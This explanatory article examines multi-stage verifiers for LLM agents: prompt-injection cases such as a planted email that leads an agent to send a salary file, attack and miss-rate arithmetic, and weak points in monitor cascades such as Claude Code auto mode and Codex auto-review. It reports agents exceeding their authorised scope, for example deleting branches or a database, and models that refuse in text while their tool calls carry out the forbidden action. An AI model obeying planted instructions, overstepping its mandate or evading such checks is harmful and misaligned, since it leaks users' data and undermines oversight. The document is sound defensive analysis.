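# Multi-stage response verification for LLM agents

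## What an agent does and where a verifier stands

Multi-stage response verification puts an LLM agent's output through a series of checks before it takes effect. An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly requests tools, such as a mail client or a command line, and reads what they return until it has finished its task. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on a mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone reviews it. Developers therefore add verifiers, which are rules, models or people that can allow, block or change an answer or a tool request before it takes effect. Each check is a stage with its own inputs, test and possible outcomes. A pipeline may combine fixed rules, a fast classifier, a slower reasoning model, a replay of the agent's decision and a human reviewer.

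### The agent loop

Take an email assistant whose user types: summarise today's unread mail and draft a reply to each message. The assistant has tools for reading mail, saving drafts, sending mail and opening files in the user's cloud drive. Five messages are waiting. Four are ordinary. The fifth comes from outside the company and explains that, under a new audit procedure, the file of staff salaries must go to an address given in the message. The run then proceeds like this:

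1. The user's task enters the model's context, the running text from which the model generates everything it writes. The developer's standing instructions are already there.
2. The model writes a tool request: the name of a function and its arguments, here "list unread mail, date today". So far this is only text, and nothing outside the model has changed.
3. The software around the model runs the function and adds the tool result, the full text of the five messages, to the context.
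4. The model reads the longer context and writes its next request, for instance to save a draft reply to the first message. Steps 3 and 4 repeat as often as the task needs.
5. At some point the model writes text with no tool request in it. The loop stops, and that text goes to the user as the final answer.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the context at step $t$ of the agent's loop as $H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$, where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A$ the agent's earlier actions and $O$ the tool results so far. The model samples its next action from a distribution conditioned on all of $H_t$, including $O$, which may contain text written by a stranger. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers mark off the parts of the context with separators, but the model still processes everything as one sequence,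 so text in a tool result can pass for an instruction. Planting such text is called indirect prompt injection. In the example, after reading the fifth message, the model may write requests to open the salary file and send it to the outside address, neither of which the user intended.

### Where a check can stand

The earliest place for a verifier is between the tool and the agent, where it reads the five messages before the agent does. It can delete the suspect passage, withhold the message or stop the run. If it succeeds, the agent never turns to the salary file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a milder version for the company's coding agent. A probe scans each tool result and, when the content looks like a hijacking attempt, adds a warning telling the agent to treat it as suspect.

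A verifier in this position has to judge words before they have caused anything, which is difficult. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, that sentence is material to report. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. An injection also doesn't have to sound like a command. In an example from He and colleagues, a paragraph got past PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. The paragraph described a "post-onboarding protocol" that required someone to collect all Slack messages and send them to an outside site for an audit.

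A verifier can also check a request after the agent writes it and before the software runs it. The agent may already be following the attacker's message, but blocking the request still keeps the salary file inside the company. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) distinguishes tools that read (fetching a page, opening an email), through which injections arrive, from tools with side effects (sending, deleting, running commands), which the attacker wants to use. Blocking matters most for sending, since no later stage can recall an email. Blocking the request to open the file also helps, because text that never enters the context cannot leak from it. A block does not undo the effects of earlier requests.

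By the time the agent writes its final answer, its tools have finished acting, so checking the answer is too late to stop a file that went out at step 4. The check can still stop harm carried by the text itself, such as a false figure in the summary or a secret copied into it. The defence proposed by He and colleagues examines tool requests and returns the final answer untouched, leaving attacks of this sort out of scope. That boundary is reasonable for one stage but not for a whole pipeline, because returned text can also trigger actions. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line assistant in which an instruction in one spreadsheet cell led the model to encode data from other rows into its answer as a terminal control sequence. The macOS Terminal program interpreted the sequence and sent the data out in a DNS request, which a computer uses to look up an internet address,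 without the model calling any tool to send it.

### Four causes, one check

An attacker is only one reason why an agent might ask to send the salary file. Anthropic lists four causes of a dangerous action, and the example can illustrate all of them:

- Prompt injection is the case of the fifth message.
- An overeager action is a harmful step that the agent takes in trying to help, beyond what the user authorised. A colleague writes to ask about pay bands, and the agent sends over the whole file.
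- An honest mistake comes from misjudging what a step affects, say by taking an outside address for an internal one.
- A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not then see this in practice, though it evaluated every model it released for it.

Agents can cause serious harm even without an attacker. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four agent products on 500 harmless tasks, about 7,500 runs in all, and counted how often the agent went outside its authorised scope. Three products with permissive defaults did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. OpenHands, which stops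 to ask before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The paper also cites a 2026 migration in which a Cursor agent erased PocketOS's production database, together with the backup on the same volume.

Scanning tool results does not catch these failures, since there is no hostile text to find. Checking requests can work, because all four causes lead to a function name with arguments, and the verifier can check whether the user authorised that call. Anthropic writes, "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action." Suppose an agent reads a file containing an instruction to post the user's credentials to a web address, and then tries to do so. The verifier does not need to have seen the file, because posting credentials to an outside address conflicts with what the user asked for, whatever prompted it.

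Qu and colleagues define an overeager action similarly. An action is overeager if it is outside the set $A$ of actions that the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises, and it either changes something or reads a location listed as sensitive. The definition does not depend on the agent's motive. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* extends this idea to a threat model that includes a fully compromised model, one that obeys every injected instruction and tries every attack in the library. Even then, no call with side effects may run if it differs from what the user's request authorises.

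Everything now depends on $A$, which users rarely write down. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines the user's "effective mandate" as the scope that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised, given the literal request and any explicit limits. Inferring that scope is hard for agents, and there is no obvious reason it should be easy for verifiers. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, the rate of overeager runs in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A single check on requests may also work better against some causes than others. Anthropic tuned its check to overeager actions and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had examples of.

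### Counting the errors

Suppose testers run the email assistant 50 times with the planted message in the inbox. The agent ignores the message in 30 runs and asks to send the salary file in the other 20. The verifier blocks 17 of those requests and passes 3. The miss rate, the share of harmful items that the verifier lets through, is 3 out of 20, or 15%. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 3 out of 50, or 6%. Without the verifier, the attack success rate would have been 20 out of 50, or 40%.

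People often confuse these two numbers, which makes verifiers look better than they are. An agent that ignores most injections will have a low attack success rate even with a poor verifier or none at all. The rate also depends on whether the testers used static attacks, which are fixed in advance, or adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises against the defence and which usually succeed more often.

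Now the testers give the assistant 40 ordinary tasks with ten tool requests each and no attacker. The verifier blocks 8 of the 400 harmless requests, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, is 2%. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the defended agent completes when nobody attacks it. Suppose the assistant completed 32 of the 40 tasks before the verifier was added. If the eight blocks fall in eight different tasks that it would have completed, and it finds another route in two of them, it now completes 26. A 2% false positive rate has then cut benign utility from 80% to 65%, because a task with many tool requests gives the verifier many chances to block a harmless one.

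*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment in which an agent handles simulated email, bank, travel and Slack accounts while the messages and pages its tools return contain attackers' instructions. After each run, fixed code rather than a language model checks the accounts and the agent's output to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

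In this environment, He and colleagues tested a small classifier that scans tool results, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Against an attack that poses as an important message from the user, the classifier cut the attack success rate from 33.0% to 4.3% over 882 cases. It also cut benign utility from 57.6% to 32.6% over 92 tasks, so the agent lost more than two-fifths of its useful work, which the attack figures alone don't show.

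### Attacks that keep the right tool

The user asked only for summaries and drafts, so sending the salary file takes a tool that the task does not need. He and colleagues call this a control-flow attack. A data-flow attack uses the tools that the task already needs and changes only their arguments. For example, one of the four ordinary messages might come from a customer asking where to pay an invoice, and the planted message might contain a false notice that the company's account number has changed. The agent then saves a draft reply, as the user asked, with the attacker's account number in it.

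Control-flow attacks are fairly easy to limit. Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted data, then withheld the rest. This alone reduced attack success to 7.5% with GPT-4o. But in 17% of their test cases, the tools the task needed were also enough for the attack, so a shorter tool list does not help. The verifier has to check the arguments in these cases, which is difficult because the correct arguments often come from untrusted content too. Better engineering does not obviously remove this difficulty. A reply to an email, for example, has to use what the email contains. A rule against values taken from incoming mail would block both the attack and the task, so the verifier needs some way to tell which value, such as an account number, is the right one.

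In two studies, defences often missed attacks that altered a tool call's arguments. Wang and colleagues tested defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, with tasks whose next step depended on what the agent had just read. Progent and MELON, which examine tool requests, stopped nearly all attacks that switched the tool, but did little better than no defence against attacks that altered a parameter. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports a trained detector that caught 86.9% of attacks when both the arguments and the tool results had been tampered with, but 36.8% when only the arguments had. The lower figure is based on 57 cases from a single training run, so its exact value is unreliable, but the difference between the two figures is large.

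The problem also affects a model newer than GPT-4o-mini. Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo cases in which attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, even with no added defence. They rewrote each attack so that it altered only arguments or output, stayed on the user's topic and took effect only under a stated condition. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded with no added defence, and eight succeeded with MELON. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before reading untrusted data, let through only one, but the agent then completed just 27.5% of the users' tasks. The rewriting changed three properties at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the arguments, and with 40 cases, one success moves the rate by 2.5 points. Still, a perfect score on the original cases was a poor predictor of performance on the rewritten ones.

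Some attacks in this family don't change any of the agent's tool requests. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a user who asks for a hotel recommendation, and a hotel listing that contains a planted instruction to always select that hotel. The agent searches for hotels and reads the listings as it should, and only the hotel name in its answer is wrong.

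## Checking a written answer before it is returned

In the planted hotel listing example, only the answer is left to check. A verifier holds the finished text while testing it, then releases it, cuts part of it or blocks it.

Multi-stage response verification is the third layer of a defence that appeared in November 2025 for agents that answer from retrieved documents. The first layer is a content filter. It turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for documents whose embeddings are far from those of normal documents. The second layer is a set of ranked system instructions that establish which commands take priority. The third layer runs two tests on the model's answer.

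One test compares the answer with an expected behaviour profile, which describes the usual length, tone and content of answers to this kind of task. For the email assistant, the profile might specify a few short summaries in a neutral tone. A 2,000-word reply would not fit that profile, nor would a link with a request to log in again. The other test uses a small classifier, a model trained to distinguish normal answers from compromised ones. If either test flags the answer, the verifier removes the suspect passages or rejects the whole answer.

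A profile works best when the answer has a fixed form. It does little against the hotel attack, because swapping one hotel's name for another barely changes the answer's length and doesn't change its tone. It also does little against a draft reply with the wrong account number. A classifier given only the answer has the same weakness, because a recommendation for the attacker's hotel looks like any other recommendation. Both tests detect attacks that change what an answer looks like, but they can miss attacks that only swap one value for another.

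### False positives that fall

The designers ran 847 attack cases and 500 harmless contexts through seven models, adding one layer at a time.

| Layers in place | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | not applicable |
| Content filter | 41.0% | 8.2% |
| Filter and ranked instructions | 23.4% | 6.4% |
| Filter, instructions and answer verification | 8.7% | 5.7% |

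The answer verifier, the last step in the table, stopped about 63% of the attacks that had survived the first two layers, which makes it useful but weak as a final defence. The full system kept 94.3% of the undefended agents' task performance.

The false positive rate falls from 8.2% to 6.4% to 5.7% as layers are added, which is odd. If the content filter wrongly blocks 41 of the 500 harmless contexts (8.2%), and every layer can block but none can reinstate, more layers cannot lower that number. For the rate to drop to 5.7%, or roughly 28 contexts, a later layer must have released something the filter had blocked, or somebody must have loosened the filter between runs. The designers do not specify any rule for overturning an earlier block. The drop from 8.2% to 6.4% is harder to explain, since ranked instructions only affect how the model treats text that reaches it.

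The results also call for caution because the seven models were already old when they came out. The attacks were static, so the 8.7% figure is a poor guide to what an attacker who knows about the verifier could achieve. The designers also describe the verifier as a possible single point of failure.

### A judge that can overrule

A later stage can lower the false positive rate if it has the authority to overrule an earlier one. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and measures the effect of that authority. Its premise is that the evidence for a bad exchange often lies partly in the prompt and partly in the answer. A request for a phishing email "for staff training" looks respectable, but the answer may contain a working method of stealing passwords. An answer explaining how a piece of malware works looks alarming unless the reader has seen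 from the question that the user was analysing it.

The system uses three language models with different instructions, all of which receive both the prompt and the answer:

1. The Safety Analyst decides whether the answer contains harm that someone could use, such as working code or step-by-step directions, as opposed to a general explanation.
2. The Task Analyst decides what the user is after. It separates requests for new content from requests to translate, summarise or analyse existing content, and looks for innocent framing around a harmful aim.
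3. Each analyst reads the other's assessment and may revise its own.
4. The Judge reads the whole exchange and allows or blocks the answer.

The Judge weighs severity and purpose rather than counting votes. Severe, procedural harm outweighs an innocent-looking task, and a clearly legitimate purpose outweighs a flag based only on alarming wording.

Thota and colleagues compared this with two fixed rules. Blocking whenever either analyst raised a flag caught 94.1% of harmful exchanges but also blocked 22.1% of harmless ones. Blocking only when both agreed lowered the false positive rate to 4.2% but caught only 70.4% of harmful exchanges. With the two rounds and the Judge, the system caught 91.8% and wrongly blocked 6.2%. Its detection rate was 2.3 points lower than the either-flag rule's, but it produced almost three-quarters fewer false positives. It took 2.81 seconds per exchange, compared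 with 1.43 seconds for a single model that reasons before deciding.

It is less clear how much of this comes from having separate analysts. Thota and colleagues say that neither analyst sees the other's reasoning in the first round, so that a misleading prompt cannot affect the judgement of harm. But the instructions they print for the Task Analyst include evaluating "the safety analyst's analysis", and in their sample dialogue its first turn builds on the Safety Analyst's verdict. If the experiments ran that way, the Task Analyst was partly reviewing the Safety Analyst's work, and an early mistake could carry over.

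Thota and colleagues' headline result is an average attack success rate of 4.1% over 18 dataset settings, but they define this as the share of unsafe exchanges that the verifier allows, which is a miss rate. The comparison of rules above implies a miss rate of 8.2% for the same system, presumably on a different mix of data. One of the 18 settings uses cases from AgentDojo, where the verifier allowed 5.1% of unsafe exchanges. This figure is not comparable to the usual AgentDojo results, which measure whether the attacker's goal was achieved, because the verifier judged pairs of texts and was given no tool requests.

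If a Judge takes good reasons into account, attackers can supply them. When another model rewrote the harmful prompts once to sound educational or defensive, the miss rate rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. That model had no feedback from the verifier to help it improve the rewrites.

### Reading the answer with its prompt

Stronger evidence that an answer check should see the prompt comes from people who spent a long time trying to break one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get forbidden information out of a model, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version had one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. Attackers got past the second by having the model disguise what it wrote. In one trick, the model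 referred to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the prompt.

The replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It runs while the model is still writing, on a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. If the check needed the complete text, the user would have to wait until the model finished to see any of the answer.

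Paid testers then looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, each defined as a single attack that drew substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but both counts are small. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. A later version that also reads prompt and answer together had 5 in 569,000, almost the same rate as the first exchange classifier. This second result makes luck a less likely explanation for the drop, although Cunningham and colleagues had changed the questions and the testers' rewards by then.

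The attacker in these tests is the user, so the instructions for the disguise are in the prompt, where the classifier can read them. With indirect prompt injection, they are in a tool result. For example, if a user asks for a hotel recommendation and the agent follows an instruction planted in the hotel listings, its recommendation is still consistent with the request. To catch the planted instruction, a verifier would also have to compare the answer with the listings, which would expose the verifier to the attacker's text.

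### Reviewers in a chain

Another approach passes the answer through several models in turn. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tests two arrangements and reports that every attack failed. In the first, one model answers the query and a second, the Guard, checks the answer before the user sees it. The Guard removes secrets, blocks forbidden strings and enforces the expected format. For example, if the application always replies in three bullet points and an attacker asks for a secret fourth, the Guard can catch the attack by counting the bullet points. In the second arrangement, a Coordinator classifies the query before the main model reads it and answers suspected attacks with a fixed refusal.

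The abstract reports 400 attack instances and a success rate of 0%, but half of those instances were run without the defence. Of the 200 defended runs, 100 used a plain rule filter instead of either arrangement, and the filter's patterns came from the same collection of attacks it was tested on. The other 100 were split evenly between the two arrangements, with each set of 50 drawn from 15 distinct attacks. Without a defence, 15 of the 50 attacks on the first arrangement and 10 of the 50 on the second succeeded, so the 0% for these arrangements is based on 25 attacks that needed stopping. Even if 50 trials were fully independent and no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

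The rule filter also scored zero, so the test does not show whether a model that interprets meaning works better than a list of known patterns. The protected models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, were small and dated. Hossain and colleagues write that the system remained fully functional for harmless queries, but they give no false positive rate, and a Guard that refused everything would also have stopped every attack. They leave adaptive and indirect attacks to later work.

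Some reviewers can rewrite an answer as well as block it. Gosmar, Dahl and Gosmar (2025) describe a pipeline of this kind in *Prompt Injection Detection and Mitigation via AI Multi-Agent NLP Frameworks*. One model writes an answer, a second rewrites it to remove any trace of injection, and a third revises it again to fit policy. A fourth model scores all three versions. The researchers ran 500 attack prompts through the pipeline and report that the average vulnerability score improved at each step.

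The paper's own worked example shows how checking can make an answer worse. The attack prompt told the model to disregard its security settings and reveal hidden text. The first model correctly refused. The second replaced the refusal with an offer to help and a request for more context about "analyzing potential prompt injection markers", which the user had never mentioned. It had apparently treated its own instructions as the user's question. The third model improved the wording but didn't correct the mistake.

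The score still improved. The scoring model rated the attack's success at zero for all three texts, correctly, since nothing leaked. But on consistency with policy it gave the refusal 0 and the two off-topic replies 0.75 and 0.875. Gosmar and colleagues defend the result by saying that the later replies came with notes explaining the suspected attack, which help with auditing. Notes are useful, but a reviewer can attach them without changing a correct answer. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer came from the same Llama family as the models it was scoring.

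Removing a passage or rejecting an answer has drawbacks, but neither adds new text. Rewriting does, and in a chain of rewriting stages the last rewrite reaches the user unchecked. At a minimum, such a system needs a comparison of the final text with the original and a count of the good answers that the reviewers make worse.

### A clean answer after a harmful call

All of these designs check text, and an agent's text may not accurately reflect what the agent has done. Suppose the email assistant has sent the salary file to the outside address and now writes: "You had five messages today. I have saved a draft reply to each." Every check in this section could pass this reply because its length and tone are right and it matches the prompt.

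An attacker can try to keep any clue of a harmful action out of an agent's final response, so that a verifier reading only that response cannot detect it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and also leave no clue of it in the final response. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Only 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying.

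The mismatch also occurs when no one is trying to hide it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its text while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 interactions and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The prompt mattered a great deal. When it stressed safety, the corresponding rate for the Claude model in the test was 1.0%. An answer check would pass those 211 refusals, and a team that monitors its agent by counting refusals would log them as successes.

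*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open-weight models on plain harmful requests and found that the model issued the retrieval call before declining in words, so the refusal came too late to prevent the call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its behaviour with tools. In the worst cases, models with tools failed to refuse up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A developer who tests an agent by reading its answers to harmful requests may therefore approve one that will carry out the same requests when it has tools.

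Giving the verifier a list of the tool calls helps it notice when the assistant's summary leaves out an email in which it sent a file. The verifier can then alert a person, who may be able to change a leaked password or cancel a payment that hasn't cleared, but can't unsend the file. If the surrounding software responds to a rejected answer by running the whole task again, the assistant may well send the file a second time.

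## Passing tool requests through rules, a fast filter, a slower review and a person

Tool requests are hard to check before they run mainly because there are so many. An agent on a long job can make hundreds, nearly all harmless, and sending each one to a person or to a model that reasons at length would take too long. Developers therefore build cascades, in which a fast stage settles most requests and passes only the doubtful ones to a slower stage.

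Anthropic has published the design and error rates of one such cascade, Claude Code's auto mode. Before auto mode, users could approve each command and file change by hand, turn off the approval prompts, or set up a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and commands an agent can reach, whatever a model decides. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of the prompts. It launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). In this mode, a model makes approval decisions in place of the user.

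### Three tiers

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues will review before accepting. The agent reads several files, edits two, and then asks to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the shared server.

The file reads run immediately because tier 1 is an allowlist of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search. Tier 1 also includes any rules the user has added, though auto mode suspends those broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The edits also run immediately, because tier 2 allows changes to files inside the project directory, where the user can inspect them later through version control.

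The force-push goes to tier 3, along with other shell commands, web fetches and changes outside the project. There a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, checks the request in up to two stages. The first is a fast filter, in which the model writes a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". The request runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the same model receives the same input again, except that the last instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding, so the software can reuse almost all of the filter's computation for this slower review. In both stages the model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no tool results.

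The model's prompt sets the order of the tests:

1. Block rules come first. The default set has more than twenty, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, cross a trust boundary, or bypass review and affect other people's work.
2. Exceptions follow, for harmless actions that a block rule happens to match, such as installing a package that the project already lists.
3. User intent comes last. The model asks whether the user authorised this action, which is a narrower question than whether the action relates to the user's goal.

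The force-push matches a block rule and no exception. The user said "clean up" without mentioning overwriting history, so the model should block the request. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would also block that, since the user never named that job and it could have belonged to someone else.

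An agent may also hand part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. The classifier checks the task when the agent delegates it, and checks the subagent's actions again before the results go back. It can refuse the task at the first check, but at the second it can only add a warning to the results, which the agent still receives.

Anthropic has changed several details since March. By November 2026, its *Permission modes* listed Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier and described it as checking changes to certain protected files, even inside the project. The user's own rules now come first. They can block an action or force a prompt to the user, and the classifier cannot overturn either. Anthropic's configuration guide also divides block rules into soft and hard ones. Exceptions and explicit requests can lift a soft rule, so "force-push this branch" permits the force-push. Nothing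 the user types can lift a hard rule, and the built-in hard rule blocks sending private data outside.

### The price of fewer false alarms

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

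| | False positives, real traffic (10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The review removes nearly all the false positives but more than doubles the misses. This trade-off is built into the design because the review receives only the requests that the filter flagged. It can release those requests, but it can't catch the ones the filter missed.

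The arithmetic needs conditional rates, meaning the review's error rates on the requests that actually reach it. Let $m_1$ be the filter's miss rate and $f_1$ its false positive rate. Let $r$ be the share of flagged dangerous requests that the review releases, and $k$ the share of flagged harmless requests that it keeps blocked. When both stages must flag a request to block it, the combined miss rate $M$ and false positive rate $F$ are

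$$M = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,r, \qquad F = f_1\,k.$$

A dangerous request gets through if the filter misses it, or if the filter catches it and the review clears it. Based on Anthropic's figures, $k = 0.4/8.5$, or about 5%, so the review clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also clears $r = (0.17 - 0.066)/(1 - 0.066)$, or about 11%, of the dangerous requests the filter catches. For the synthetic leaks, $r$ is about 4%.

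Testing the review alone on ordinary traffic could not produce these numbers, because ordinary traffic is mostly easy and the review only receives requests that the filter has flagged as suspicious. Multiplying the two stages' separately measured error rates assumes that the stages err independently, which is unlikely when both are the same model reading the same text.

The rule for combining the stages could also run the other way, with either stage able to block on its own. Then

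$$M = m_1\,s, \qquad F = f_1 + (1 - f_1)\,t,$$

where $s$ is the share of the filter's misses that the other stage misses too, and $t$ is the share of harmless requests passed by the filter that the other stage blocks. Anthropic's table can't supply $s$ or $t$, because the review never ran on what the filter passed. It does set limits. The combined miss rate could be no higher than 6.6%, and the false positive rate could be no lower than 8.5%. At that rate, a session with 200 harmless requests would suffer about 17 wrongful blocks. The deployed cascade would make about one.

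### How far to trust 17%

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 actions. A 95% confidence interval around 9 out of 52 runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the classifier might miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three. The estimate that the review releases 11% of real dangers is shakier still, since it rests on five or six actions. (The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't explain.)

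Anthropic's set of 52 actions leaves out harm that nobody noticed, because an action had to catch somebody's attention to be included. A classifier may well do worse on unnoticed harm. Qu and colleagues make a related complaint, that the company's test covers one agent on cases that outsiders cannot examine.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might identify the force-push as dangerous but treat "clean up the PR" as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

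### Ten dangerous requests in ten thousand

Even a low false positive rate produces many wrongful blocks when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests that reach the classifier are dangerous, and apply Anthropic's rates for real traffic and real overeager actions:

| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the classifier | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged by the fast filter | 9.3 | 849 |
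| Still blocked after the review | 8.3 | 40 |
| Allowed to run | 1.7 | 9,950 |

Only about one in 92 of the filter's flags is correct. After the review, about one block in six is correct, so most blocks still stop harmless work. The cascade saves a lot of computation because the model reasons about some 860 requests instead of 10,000. Its remaining failures are easy to overlook because the user can't tell the two dangerous requests that run from the 9,950 harmless ones.

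The figure of 10 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Published rates of overeager behaviour are much higher, but they aren't directly comparable. *SNARE* (2026) reports that coding agents took unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it used scenarios designed to elicit such actions, and it counts whole tasks, each of which may contain dozens of requests. A developer who wants the base rate for a particular agent has to sample and label that agent's own traffic.

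Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 real-traffic tool calls behind the 0.4% figure include calls that tiers 1 and 2 would have allowed anyway. If they do, the false positive rate on requests that reach the classifier is higher than 0.4%, and fewer than one block in six would be correct.

### Stages that fail together

If verifiers fail independently and any one of them can block a request, adding more stages drives the miss rate towards zero. When each verifier misses 10% of dangerous requests, two together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%.

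Now suppose that half of each verifier's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps 5% of dangerous requests look authorised to anyone who reads only the conversation, and every verifier reads only the conversation. Write $h$ for the share of dangerous requests that defeats every stage, and $q$ for the chance that a stage misses any other dangerous request. With $n$ stages the miss rate is

$$M_n = h + (1 - h)\,q^n.$$

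If $h$ is 5% and each verifier alone misses 10%, $q$ is about 5.3%. Two stages then miss 5.3% and three miss 5.0%. The second stage reduces misses about half as much as it would if failures were independent, and the third reduces them very little. Adding more stages cannot bring the miss rate below 5%.

When both stages must flag a request, shared errors do harm by leaving false alarms in place. The review in auto mode is meant to clear those alarms. If it had repeated all of them, $k$ would have been 1 and the false positive rate would have stayed at 8.5%. It cleared 95% of them, so reasoning evidently changes the same model's verdict on harmless requests. On dangerous requests, the misreading of consent that Anthropic describes looks like a shared cause of errors. Another model given the same conversation might well accept "clean up the PR" as permission too.

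Another stage helps when it can fail for a different reason than the others. Auto mode's probe reads tool results and its classifier does not, so a web page that fools the probe cannot influence the classifier directly. Both can still fail on the same attack if the page leads the agent to make a request that looks like something the user wanted. A sandbox fails for other reasons, because persuasive wording cannot change which folders the operating system lets a program write to.

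### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit inside a set folder and run local commands there, without network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex asks for permission to go beyond these limits. A separate Codex agent approves or denies the request after considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. At release, this reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort.

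An illustrative snapshot of a deployment inside OpenAI covers 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have been interrupted 720 times.

The sandbox therefore keeps most actions away from slow reasoning, as the fast filter does in auto mode. Auto-review applies slow reasoning to 7.2% of actions, and auto mode's filter sends a similar share of what it reads to slower review. The filter lets an action through when a model guesses that it is safe, whereas the sandbox does so because the action can't reach anything outside it. The sandbox's guarantee is firmer but covers a smaller range of harm, since an agent can still wreck the folder it is working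 in. Auto mode has much the same gap in tier 2.

Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of harmful cases that the verifier catches, on three tests:

- On synthetic overeager actions, recall was 90.3%, so the reviewer missed 9.7%.
- On synthetic prompt injections it was 99.3%, but that figure covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside sites. Over all the attack categories, including destructive deletion and tampering with data, it was 90.2%. The developers say that most of the extra misses weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed with the verdict.
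- On the hard version of MonitoringBench it was 96.1%. Here the test counted a whole run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than rejecting each harmful action.

Auto-review's 9.7% and auto mode's 17% can't show whether Codex has the better verifier, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the cases in Anthropic's own synthetic set, but those were data leaks, a different kind of harm.

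In OpenAI's usability test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that employees had approved in March 2026. This is a fair measure of how rarely the reviewer would annoy employees, but it is a poor measure of false positives if they approved some harmful requests out of habit, because approving those would count in the reviewer's favour.

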